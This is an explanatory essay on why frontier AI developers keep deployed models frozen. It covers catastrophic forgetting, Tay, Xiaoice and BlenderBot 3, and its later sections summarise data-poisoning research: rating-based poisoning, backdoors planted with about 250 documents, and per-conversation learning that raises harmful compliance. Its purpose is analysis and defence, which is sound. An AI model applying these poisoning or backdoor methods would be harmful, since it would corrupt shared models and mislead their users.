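# Why frontier AI developers have hesitated to let deployed models learn from their users

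## What live learning means and what deployed models do instead

Large language models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers train these models on very large amounts of text, stop the training, test the result and release it. The model then answers millions of people without changing. If someone corrects ChatGPT's account of Portuguese tax law on Monday, the correction won't improve the answers other people get on Tuesday.

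Developers could in principle let a released model keep learning from the people who use it. Researchers have built systems that do this, and at least one company has put something close to it into a product. The developers of the most capable general models, known as frontier models, have mostly held back. Explanations for their caution include the fate of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that turned abusive in 2016 after contact with the public; the danger that people will deliberately feed a model bad material; the chance that a new version will be worse than the old one; safety tests done on a version no longer in use; privacy law; and the cost of running many different copies. Some of these explanations are stronger than others, and judging them requires a clear idea of what the companies are declining to do, because they already learn from their users in several ways.

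### Weights, training and the freeze

A neural network's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence with its last word missing: "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." Early in training the model's guesses are close to random. The training program compares each guess with the word that actually came next, calculates for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made that word more likely, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. After millions of sentences the model predicts "right", "around" or "back" far more often than "purple".

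Later stages of training nudge the weights in the same way but with other targets. Often the target is a reward signal, a score used to determine which outputs to make more likely. One of these stages is safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. Its effects are stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and geography.

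The developer then stops training and freezes the weights. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the usual life of a model as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and notes that the freeze is easy to miss although much depends on it. Freezing produces a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one moment. Testers examine that copy, and users then get the same one. The documentation for a released checkpoint includes a benchmark report, a review by people who tried to make the model misbehave, integration tests, and sometimes an outside sign-off. According to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), each document refers to one specific set of weights.

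During a chat, the computer reads the model's weights but doesn't change them, so two people can use the same weights at the same time without affecting each other. The software puts the earlier turns of the conversation in front of the user's new message and feeds the whole text through the network, which produces the next word or piece of a word. The software adds that to the text and runs the network again.

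The model can still appear to learn. If a user says their company never uses the word "utilise", the model will probably avoid it for the rest of the conversation. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it works because the instruction is still in the input. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that the improvement disappears once the feedback leaves the input. So although a frozen model handles an enormous variety of tasks, it "gains nothing from these interactions", according to *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026).

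People disagree about how much this matters. In *Why We Need Continual Learning*, an essay for the venture capital firm a16z, Aubakirova and Bornstein (2026) argue that some knowledge cannot be written down in a prompt, such as the visual texture that separates a tumour from harmless tissue in a scan. They want models that can absorb such knowledge into their weights after release. But they concede that supplying the right text works well and that there is a good argument it will remain the leading approach. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares prompt-based methods with several kinds of weight training and concludes that which approach works depends on what is changing in the world around the model.

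### Three questions and a scale

"Continual learning" is the usual research term, and it is too broad to pin down what companies have avoided. Live learning is narrower. A system does it when the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

1. Do the model's weights change?
2. Does interaction with users drive the change?
3. Does the change reach users without a separate release decision?

A separate release decision is a choice about one particular version of a model, which the developer freezes, examines, and could decide not to ship. I would not count a company's general policy of updating its model.

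Several arrangements fall between a model that learns nothing and one that learns constantly. They differ in whom a change affects and how hard it is to undo.

| Form | Do the weights change? | Whom a change reaches | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context within one chat | No | The person in that chat | Start a new chat |
| Memory feature | No | One user, or a team that shares the notes | Delete the note |
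| Periodic retraining on user data | Yes, in a new version | Every user, after release | Go back to the previous version |
| Frequent shared updates | Yes, as often as several times a day | Every user | Go back to an earlier checkpoint and lose what came after it |
| Per-user adapter | Only in a small added set | One user or organisation | Delete the adapter |
| Test-time training | Yes, while the model is answering | The person asking, unless the system keeps the change | Discard the changed weights and reload the original |

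Memory features are most often mistaken for live learning. ChatGPT can greet a returning user by name because the product saved a note outside the model and added it to the input with the new message. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that storing information outside the model matters in practice, because someone can delete a harmful document that a system retrieves, but nobody knows a reliable way to remove one harmful pattern from the weights.

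Frontier developers mostly change a model's weights through periodic retraining. They collect conversations and ratings, train a new version offline, test it and release it. Providers do this centrally in cycles of weeks to months, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026). Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because companies publish little about how often they replace the model behind a product.

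Frequent shared updates shorten that cycle to hours. A shared update is any weight change that reaches every user of the model, including a yearly release. If a few thousand programmers reject a certain style of suggestion in the morning, everyone may see less of it by evening, including people who liked it.

With a per-user adapter, the developer leaves the common model frozen and trains a small set of extra weights that runs on top of it for one customer. A law firm's adapter could learn the firm's drafting habits without affecting other customers. Aubakirova and Bornstein see this isolation as the main attraction, because a developer can swap or update an adapter without touching the rest of the model. But it means that when one customer's adapter learns to avoid a mistake, other customers still encounter it. The provider also has to serve many models instead of one, which raises a separate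 question of cost.

The rows of the table differ both in how often the weights change and in how many people a change reaches, so they can't be ranked on a single scale. A provider could update one user's adapter once a year after a week of testing, or after every message, which would be live learning that reaches only that user.

In test-time training, a system updates its weights on material such as a long document or a hard problem while it is working on the answer, using the same procedure as ordinary training. If it then discards the updated weights, this is more like a chat's context than a new version of the model. If it keeps them and uses them for the next person, users are changing the shared model as they use it. Some research systems already do something similar. *CLaaS* (2026) collects records of what a deployed agent did, trains on them in the background and feeds the improvements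 back to the agent.

"Undo" has two meanings here. If a new version misbehaves, the developer can undo the whole update by restoring the old checkpoint. Removing one person's contribution while keeping the rest is much harder. The table mostly uses "undo" in the first sense. In *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, Anthropic tells users who switch off training that their data will stay in models it has already trained and in training runs that have already started. It promises only to leave their stored chats out of future runs.

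### Where the definition gets difficult

When a user clicks the thumbs-up under an answer, the click can become part of the reward signal for a later model, months afterward. The user's behaviour then helps to change the weights, but this is periodic retraining rather than live learning, because the developer trains a new version, tests it and chooses to release it before the click affects the deployed model. The delay can be very long, since Anthropic keeps feedback for up to five years under its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). When someone rates an answer, OpenAI may also train on the entire conversation, even if that person has opted out of training, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

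**Some AI agents rewrite their own notes or instructions.** They edit files as they work, such as a list of the user's preferences, lessons from failed attempts, or even the instructions they read at the start of each session. Such an agent can behave quite differently in June than it did in January, without anyone deciding to release a new version. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts this as continual learning, which it defines to include updates to an agent's weights (θ), to a lasting state kept outside the weights (*s*), or to both.

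Live learning covers only changes to the weights, θ, so the note-keeping agent falls outside it. I think that is the right place to draw the line, because anyone can open the notes, read them, and delete the bad ones, which is not possible with weights. But an agent's behaviour can still change while its weights stay frozen. A misleading note can do lasting damage too, and a safety test run with an empty notes file gives little evidence about how the agent will behave with forty pages of notes.

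Cursor sells a code editor with built-in AI models. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that the company trains its Composer model on users' responses and can ship a new checkpoint about every five hours. Cursor first runs each checkpoint through automatic tests for regressions, meaning losses of quality compared with the previous version, and deploys it if the results are good.

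Cursor's process is better described as live learning with a filter than as periodic retraining, because checkpoints ship routinely unless they fail the test. It does follow the steps of periodic retraining at high speed. Cursor collects data, trains, tests and releases, each checkpoint is frozen for the few hours that people use it, and Cursor can decline to ship a bad one. But the company sets the pass mark in advance and applies it several times a day, which makes the test part of the learning process and leaves no time for a fresh safety review. The process would be closer to periodic retraining if a person studied each checkpoint before approving it, but Jackson and colleagues do not say who, if anyone, does that.

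The Cursor case does show that the two differ in degree. As the time between updates shrinks from five months to five hours, testing at some point becomes a routine step in a repeated process instead of a separate event.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Neural networks tend to lose old abilities when they train on new material. This problem comes up in nearly every discussion of changing weights after release, and researchers call its severe form catastrophic forgetting.

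A network with only two weights can show the mechanism. Suppose it multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, so its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. With both weights at 1, it has learned task A, which is to answer 2 when the inputs are (1, 1). It is then trained only on task B, which is to answer 0 when the inputs are (1, 0). It starts out answering 1, so training lowers w₁ to 0. Training doesn't change w₂, because the second input is 0 and w₂ has no effect on the answer. The network now gets task B right, but it answers 1 on task A instead of 2.

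Training on A and B together would find values that satisfy both tasks (w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2), but training on B alone never changes w₂, so it can't reach them. Periodic retraining handles this problem better than a naive stream of updates because a developer training the model offline can mix old data with new.

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts the classic demonstration, in which the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network the 17 single-digit additions that involve a one, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1, until it got all of them right. They then taught it the additions that involve a two. Within five rounds of the new lessons, its accuracy on the old sums had fallen from 100% to 20%. After ten rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth the network got none of them right. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a competing list also forget,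 but gradually. French traces the difference to the network's use of one shared set of weights for everything it learns, which lets it generalise from one example to another but also lets new lessons overwrite old ones.

Those networks were tiny, and modern results are milder. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compares almost 30 combinations of model and training method, before and after the extra training that developers commonly apply to a base model. Across 12 public benchmarks, it counts the questions that a model answered correctly before this training and got wrong afterwards. An average score can hide such losses, since a model that forgets one president and learns another gets the same score. The paper also corrects for lucky guesses. Two models that guess at random on two-option questions would appear to show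 25% forgetting, because the first gets half the questions right and the second gets half of those wrong.

Forgetting was low to moderate overall, well below what much of the earlier research had suggested. It spiked on questions about culture and general knowledge, while performance in mathematics often improved substantially. Larger models tended to forget less. This is good evidence against the idea that any further training wrecks a language model. It is weaker evidence about live learning, because these were established training pipelines whose designers chose the data and the stopping point, whereas live learning would involve thousands of small updates from whatever users happened to type that day.

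Forgetting matters for more than trivia, because a model also learns to refuse harmful requests, and that behavior is stored in the same weights as its other skills. An update meant to improve a model's spreadsheet skills could in principle weaken those refusals, and a test of spreadsheet skills would not detect the change.

### Companies already train on their users

Despite this caution, frontier developers still use what people type. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) studied the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default and that some keep the chats indefinitely. Because policies only show what a company allows itself to do, the study could not measure how much chat data went into any given model. But OpenAI says openly that ChatGPT improves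 through further training on people's conversations with it, unless they opt out.

Business customers generally get different terms. OpenAI does not train on data from its business products or API unless the customer opts in. In 2025, Anthropic asked consumer users to choose whether their chats could train future models, but the change did not apply to its commercial services. If a consumer user agrees, Anthropic keeps their chats for five years.

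Learning from users is therefore ordinary practice at the frontier, but it happens slowly. The delay between a conversation and its effect on the model gives the developer time to filter the data, train on a mixture of old and new data, and test a fixed version. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jain (2025) wrote that most providers release a new model only every few months, while Cursor took two hours or less to roll out a checkpoint and collect the data for the next one. The dispute over live learning is about how short that delay can be and which checks developers must keep as it shrinks.

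## The Tay chatbot of 2016 and Meta's later attempt

Tay, which Microsoft put on Twitter on 23 March 2016, is the usual example of a chatbot that learned from the public with no delay. It answered anyone who wrote to it, in the voice of a young American woman. Within hours, users got it to post racist and sexist messages. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets.

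Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had found a vulnerability in Tay, and said Microsoft would bring the chatbot back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. But on 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. Tay posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then repeatedly posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. Microsoft took it offline again and never relaunched it.

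### What Tay learned and what it only repeated

Microsoft's publicity encouraged people to think that Tay was learning from its conversations. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes the chatbot's website as saying "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its replies to particular people. Neither statement settles whether the weights changed, because both are consistent with either a memory feature or periodic retraining. Later accounts were often firmer. *TayTweets with Trolls*, a Harvard student essay, treats it as fact that Tay used people's replies to refine its conversational model.

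Many of the worst tweets need no such explanation, because Tay had a "repeat after me" function that let a user dictate a slur for it to post. Nobody outside Microsoft knows whether engineers built this in or Tay picked it up from its training data, but either way the words came from the user. *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, in eWeek, reports that a company spokesperson told reporters users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", which fits this reading.

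Other tweets are harder to explain away. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered, "It was made up." eWeek describes an account that began by parroting and ended up generating charged messages of its own. There are at least four ways this could have happened:

- The text that Microsoft used to train Tay before launch already contained such claims.
- Tay was responding to hostile messages earlier in the same conversation.
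- Tay stored what users wrote and reused it as replies to other people.
- Users' messages changed Tay's weights.

Only the last of these is live learning, and Microsoft does not appear to have published a technical description of Tay that would distinguish them. Scripted replies also make the evidence harder to interpret. Tay gave safe, canned answers about Eric Garner, a black man killed by New York police in 2014, and reporters suspected that staff had started writing its tweets because some in favour of gender equality were nearly identical.

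### Xiaoice and Zo

The third explanation, stored replies, deserves more attention than it usually gets, because Microsoft had already built a chatbot that worked this way. Xiaoice launched in China in May 2014, and press reports in 2016 described Tay as similar to it or based on it. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) explains how Xiaoice produced its answers. It kept a database of paired messages and replies, taken at first from internet forums and social networks, and later also from its own chats. When a user wrote something, it retrieved up to 400 candidate replies and ranked them. By 2018 the database held more than 30 billion pairs from Xiaoice's conversations, and 70% of its responses came from those past chats.

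Xiaoice therefore reused material from its conversations on an enormous scale, and a system like that can change its behaviour without changing any weights. Microsoft did not add a neural network that composed new replies until Xiaoice's fifth generation, in August 2017, 17 months after Tay. If Tay shared Xiaoice's design, an abusive exchange could have entered its database and come back as a reply within hours. This is a guess, but it is at least as well supported as the claim that Tay retrained itself on Twitter.

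Xiaoice did not collapse as Tay did. Zhou and colleagues report that it had 660 million users by July 2018. One likely reason is filtering. Before adding a pair to the database, the software removed personal information, inappropriate content and anything that didn't suit Xiaoice's character, an affectionate 18-year-old girl. People also used the two chatbots differently. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* mentions reports of young people in China turning to Xiaoice after a break-up or the loss of a job, whereas strangers competed to make Tay say something vile. Since the filter, the platform and the users all differed, it is unclear from this comparison which of them protected Xiaoice. But Xiaoice does show that a chatbot can reuse the public's conversations without failing within a day.

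Microsoft replaced Tay in English with Zo, released in December 2016. Microsoft made Zo refuse to discuss the Middle East, the Qur'an or the Torah, even when the user's remark was friendly, though it would talk about Christianity. Critics found this absurd, and the bans didn't fully work. In 2017, during a conversation about healthcare, Zo told a reporter that the Qur'an was violent. Topic bans limit which conversations a bot will enter, but they don't remove what it has learned. Microsoft retired Zo in 2019.

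### BlenderBot 3 and the people who talked to it

Meta's attempt is a much better test, because Meta published the method, the data and many of the failures. In August 2022 the company put BlenderBot 3, a model with 175 billion weights, on a public website for adults in the United States. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) presents the model in its subtitle as an agent that "continually learns to responsibly engage". According to a footnote to "continually", however, training would take place in large successive batches and the model "is not updated online". In this report's terms, BlenderBot 3 was therefore a frozen model with periodic retraining planned.

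Users could give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and choose a reason for disliking it. A separate classifier checked both sides of the conversation and changed the subject when it detected something unsafe. In early results, users marked 0.16% of the large model's messages as rude or inappropriate, or about 15 of 9,197, compared with 0.04% for a smaller version with 3 billion weights. They liked 4.0% of the large model's messages and 3.4% of the smaller model's.

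Those low rates of rudeness count only what users reported. For the follow-up paper, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), Xu, Ju and colleagues had paid raters judge a sample from a much larger set of conversations. Users had flagged about 0.1% of the bot's messages as inappropriate, while the raters judged 1.1% to be inappropriate. At the higher rate, the 2.8 million bot messages in that set would include roughly 30,000 inappropriate replies. The users' flags also included many false alarms, since raters judged 46% of the messages reported as inappropriate to be good replies.

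Raters found 10.3% of human messages inappropriate, about nine times the bot's rate. Xu and colleagues class a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they admit is fairly arbitrary. By that measure, around 30% of participants were hostile or toxic. The bot replied inappropriately 0.6% of the time in ordinary conversations and 2.4% of the time in adversarial ones.

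Publicity seems to have strongly affected how people treated the bot. A small advertising campaign before the launch brought in far fewer hostile users than the later news coverage, after which many people came to argue about divisive politics or to ask the bot about Facebook and its chief executive. A developer that tests live learning on a quiet group of early users could badly underestimate how hostile the public will be.

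### Telling helpers from trolls

Meta's researchers expected some of this and had studied how to learn from such a crowd. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, divide users into "helpers", who give honest feedback, and "trolls", who don't. They trained a small classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels from simulated users. When all the labels came from helpers, it got 4% of test messages wrong. When they replaced half the helpers with trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, making two in five labels false, the error rate rose to 31%.

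The obvious remedy is to check each label separately. The software splits the data into parts, trains on all but one, predicts the labels for the remaining part, and discards any message where the user's label disagrees with the prediction. That cut the error to 19%. Checking users as well as messages worked better, because trolls tend to mislabel repeatedly. The software first rejects everyone whose labels disagree with the predictions too often, then removes suspicious messages from the remaining users. This cut the error to 12%, compared with 8% when the researchers removed every troll's data by hand.

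Another version gives each message a trust score instead of rejecting people outright:

score = α × (trust in this message) + (1 − α) × (average trust in the user's other messages)

Suppose a user labels a message "safe" and the classifier estimates a 90% chance that it is unsafe. Trust in that message is 0.1. If the user's other labels average 0.9 and α is 0.5, the score is 0.5. A user with an average of 0.2 gets 0.15 for the same label. With a threshold of 0.3, the software would keep the first user's label, which may be an honest disagreement, and drop the second user's.

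The results depended heavily on what the trolls did. The table below shows error rates when half of the users were trolls, and its middle column gives the rates for the user-and-message filter.

| What the trolls did | No filter | Filter | All trolls removed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the wrong label 80% of the time | 31% | 12% | 8% |
| The same, with messages that are hard to classify | 29% | 11% | 5% |
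| Labelled everything safe | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| Posted only hard-to-classify unsafe messages, all labelled safe | 21% | 28% | 5% |

The last row is worrying because the filter did worse than no filter against these users, whom Ju and colleagues call "gaslight trolls". None of the methods they tried beat ordinary training here. They suggest this is partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of the difficult messages, so the software had nothing to check the trolls against. They consider this scenario realistic, and it resembles the simplest way to train a chatbot on the public, which is to treat everything people type as a good example to imitate.

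These experiments were small, with about 200 training messages, and the researchers had scripted the trolls' behaviour. On 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3's users, judging the user as well as the message again identified bad data better than judging the message alone. But Ju and colleagues did not study what is probably the most important question for live learning, which is what happens over repeated rounds, when a model that has absorbed some bad data helps decide which data to trust next.

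### What became of BlenderBot

In June 2023, ten months after the launch, Meta published the retrained version, BlenderBot 3x. Xu and colleagues first tested their methods on the small model and found that adding all of the users' messages to the training data made it worse. Its score from an automatic judge fell from the original model's 83.3% to 79.0%. Training on the bot's own replies, sorted into good and bad, raised the score to 90.4%, and a second round raised it to 94.5%.

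The sorting relied heavily on people Meta paid. A judge trained on about 94,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from the public agreed with careful raters 80.7% of the time. One trained on about 23,000 paid ratings agreed 88.8% of the time. Combining the two sources, after removing suspicious users, raised agreement by less than half a percentage point.

For the full-size model, raters judged 94.4% of the new version's replies good, up from 85.3%. That test used conversations without unsafe content, so it is evidence of quality more than of resistance to abuse. On the most hostile conversations, learning from good and bad replies did not make the small model safer, and its share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. The researchers fixed this by training the model to decline sensitive topics. They first used a single stock refusal, but the model then deflected harmless messages too.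 They needed varied refusals and examples of when not to refuse to raise the share of safe replies above 99% without ruining the conversation.

The project worked in that the public's data made a better chatbot. Xu and colleagues call the project a proof of concept, acknowledge that problems remained, and released the conversations for other researchers. They describe one carefully supervised retraining, and no regular cycle of updates seems to have followed.

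### Does Tay show that live learning is unsafe?

The argument from Tay is usually left as a one-line warning. Written out, it goes something like this:

1. Users' messages changed Tay's weights after launch.
2. Those changes produced the offensive tweets.
3. Other systems that learn live from the public would fail in a similar way, even with better filters.
4. Therefore live learning is unsafe.

Public evidence can't settle whether Tay's weights changed as it talked with users. Learning did not cause the offensive tweets that users dictated, and it may or may not have caused the others. If the weights never changed, the episode is a warning about releasing a badly protected chatbot, and a frozen model can fail the same way.

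The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Tay is little help in assessing it, because the failure of one poorly defended chatbot isn't evidence about well-defended ones. BlenderBot is more useful, though some of its evidence supports the premise and some counts against it. Meta showed that a developer can improve a model with data from users even when nearly a third of them are hostile. It also showed that raw messages make a model worse, that filters can fail against a plausible kind of troll, and that improving a model's quality doesn't by itself make it safer. Meta also had months to sort the data, whereas a developer updating a model every few hours would have to sort all of it automatically.

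A narrower version of the argument holds up. When a company opens a well-publicised chatbot to everyone, hostile users arrive within hours, and a system that takes in their words without checks will repeat them. Tay was public for about as long as three of the five-hour update cycles that Cursor reports for its coding model. With monthly retraining, staff would have had time to discard the data. Tay's attackers were also easy to spot because they wanted everyone to see the result. Attackers who want to hide the result are a harder problem, which the later experiments on data poisoning examine.

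There is surprisingly little evidence that Tay explains what frontier developers do now. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has said that Tay greatly influenced the company's approach to AI, but he was speaking about responsibility in general and didn't mention keeping weights frozen. The clearest references come from Meta. Shuster and colleagues name Tay as an example of adversarial users, and Ju and colleagues cite the contrast between Tay and Xiaoice to argue that trolls behave differently in different places. Both groups were explaining what a chatbot that learns from the public would have to withstand, and their colleagues then opened one to the public. The idea that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keep their models frozen because of Tay seems to come more from outsiders' inferences than from the companies' own statements.

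## Data poisoning through ordinary conversations

Data poisoning means deliberately placing material in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. When a developer trains on conversations, an attacker may need only an account. Tay's attackers wanted an audience, but someone who hopes to profit from a corrupted model would want the corruption to go unnoticed.

The case against live learning on these grounds has four premises:

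1. Strangers can write some of the data that changes the model.
2. A small amount of bad data is enough to do harm.
3. Screening misses some of the bad data.
4. The damage lasts and can reach other people.

If all four are true, anyone with enough patience could change the answers that everyone else gets from a shared model that learns from the public. The evidence for the four claims is uneven. Most of it comes from models far smaller than those behind ChatGPT or Claude, and much of it concerns training that resembles periodic retraining more than live learning.

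### Strangers can write some of the data

The general risk of data poisoning is hard to dispute. Developers train on text from the public web, which anyone can add to, and the six companies whose policies King and colleagues examined appear to train on chats by default. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of the rating features in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, notes that users' ratings may also be used to train later models.

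A rating seems a much weaker tool for poisoning a model than a document, because the user only reacts to the model's answer. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) gives two more reasons why people have thought ratings fairly safe. Thousands of honest users should outweigh one dishonest one, and researchers have tended to describe training on ratings as shallow, changing a model's tone but not its knowledge.

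To test this, the researchers simulated a user with no special access, who could choose prompts and vote on answers but could not write the answers. They trained Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion weights that anyone can download, on 2,000 rated answers, 200 from the simulated attacker and the rest from an ordinary public collection of ratings. They checked their results on a second model of similar size, Qwen 2.5-7B.

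Zephyr chose a false statement about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions before the attack and 65% afterwards. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%, starting high because small models readily make things up about the stock market. The model also came to favour code that skips a standard security check, choosing it in 53% of multiple-choice questions and writing it in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. Its scores on a general-knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who monitored only that test would not have noticed the attack.

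The attack was much weaker in other respects. When the researchers asked open questions about the invented animal or the financial news, the model still gave its original answers, even after training on 5,000 examples. Getting the false answer 16% of the time took 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, and a user who cast 5,000 malicious votes would be conspicuous. The result also depended on the training method. A second common method gave figures of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open questions, though it is unclear from the paper whether the 11% is a rate or an increase. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to the first method's, which seems generous.

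They suggest that it is easier to push a model towards something it already does occasionally, such as writing careless code, than to teach it a new fact. If so, the most worrying case is coding assistants such as Cursor's Composer, which learns from programmers' responses several times a day. But the researchers did not attack any commercial product, and they acknowledge that companies may have safeguards that outsiders can't evaluate.

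### A small amount can be enough

Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data, which made large models look fairly safe. If an attacker had to control 0.1% of the data, poisoning a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Few people could get that much past a developer unnoticed.

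In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, usually on about 20 tokens per weight, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They trained 72 models in total, including repeat runs and versions with different amounts of clean text.

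The poisoned documents implanted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model wrote gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. A hundred documents did not produce the backdoor, but 250 produced it in models of every size tested, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

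The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where a finished model is trained further on a smaller set of examples. This is closer to what a developer would do with conversations. Here the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The result was similar for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public interface. Hillel and colleagues found much the same for votes. With 10,000 ordinary ratings for every 100 poisoned ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time.

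These results weaken one argument for periodic retraining, which is that a huge training run every few months is safer than a stream of small updates because each person contributes only a tiny fraction of the data. If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the dataset, dilution offers little protection. An attacker may also find a large dataset easier to poison, because it has more places to insert examples unnoticed.

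But neither team trained a model through small updates, so the studies don't show that such updates are equally risky. Souly and colleagues also found that the model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when many of them were crowded into the same training steps. They suspect that learning the backdoor depends on the number of steps that include some poison. If they are right, an attacker might do better by spreading bad examples over many small updates than by sending them all at once, but this is speculative.

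The experiments also do not show that 250 documents would be enough to corrupt a frontier model. Both backdoors planted during initial training, producing gibberish and switching from English to German, are easy behaviours to teach. Nobody knows whether something more elaborate, such as sabotaging a particular kind of task, needs many more examples. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, a small fraction of the 175 billion in BlenderBot 3. The researchers did not check whether a backdoor from initial training survives the safety training that developers apply afterwards, and they say they have not demonstrated a successful attack from start to finish.

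### The same conversations with learning on and off

Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, built a model that, unlike those in the earlier experiments, learned while someone was talking to it. After each message from the user, their system trained a small adapter on that message, kept the adapter for the rest of the conversation and then discarded it, so the learning affected only that user.

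The researchers prepared 100 scripted conversations, each with a different harmful goal. Each script had twelve user messages, the last of which made the harmful request. Each model went through every script twice, once with updates on and once with its weights frozen. The user's messages could influence the model as context in both runs, so the difference between the runs measures the effect of the updates. A separate model judged whether the final answer complied.

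They tried this on four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model complied with. Under "best of ten", a request counts as successful if the model complied in at least one of ten attempts at the final answer.

| Model | One answer, frozen | One answer, learning | Best of ten, frozen | Best of ten, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
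| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |

On average, learning raised unsafe compliance by 13 percentage points for single answers and by about 22 points for the best of ten. The two Qwen models were already easy to manipulate with frozen weights, so learning did not cause most of their failures. Its effect matters more for Llama and Gemma, which mostly resisted the scripts when frozen. Learning more than doubled their best-of-ten rates.

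Two further checks make it fairly clear that the weight changes caused the increase. In one, the models still answered the attacker's messages, but the system trained the adapter on other text, such as harmless questions about the same topic, and most of the increase disappeared. In the other, the researchers kept Qwen3-8B's adapter from the end of each conversation, deleted the conversation, and sent only the final request. The model complied at least once in ten attempts for 35% of requests with the adapter and 5% without it.

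Feng and colleagues also tested two other kinds of scripted conversation, whose earlier messages avoided openly harmful content, and the updates did not consistently make these attacks more successful. With one of them, the effect of learning on the best-of-ten rate ranged from a 16-point fall to a 4-point rise. The system in the study also trained on whatever the user typed and on nothing else, whereas a developer could be more selective about what a model learns from. All four models are small too, and the study doesn't show how large the effect would be in a frontier model with more thorough safety training.

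### Screening works well on some poison and badly on the rest

The best reply to the poisoning argument comes from the same study. Feng and colleagues ran a safety classifier, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, on each message before the final request. It flagged all 100 attack conversations, on average between the sixth and seventh message. A chat service could run this check before training on any message, and exclude flagged conversations from training without ending them.

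That perfect score calls for some caution, because the attackers were not trying to get past the classifier and the researchers don't report how often it would stop harmless conversations. A classifier that flagged every conversation would also catch every attack. Conversations without openly harmful messages seem more likely to pass such a check, but attacks that used them gained nothing from the updates.

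Inspecting the adapter instead of the messages did not work. The researchers modified an existing detector that measures whether training has made a fixed set of harmful answers more likely. On Qwen3-8B it missed all 73 successful attacks. A version that checked after every update flagged 80% of the attack conversations and 81% of ordinary ones, which makes it useless for detecting attacks. The detector probably failed because each attack mainly made the model more willing to answer one request, while the fixed set of answers covers many other requests.

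Screening is also much harder when the poison doesn't look harmful. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied an attacker who contributes to a shared training set in order to extract other people's private data from the resulting model. The researchers hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples, then tried to find them with filters that look for unusual entries and with a language model judging quality. Most versions of the filters caught none of the 100, and the best one missed more than half, because the poisoned examples read like normal, relevant contributions.

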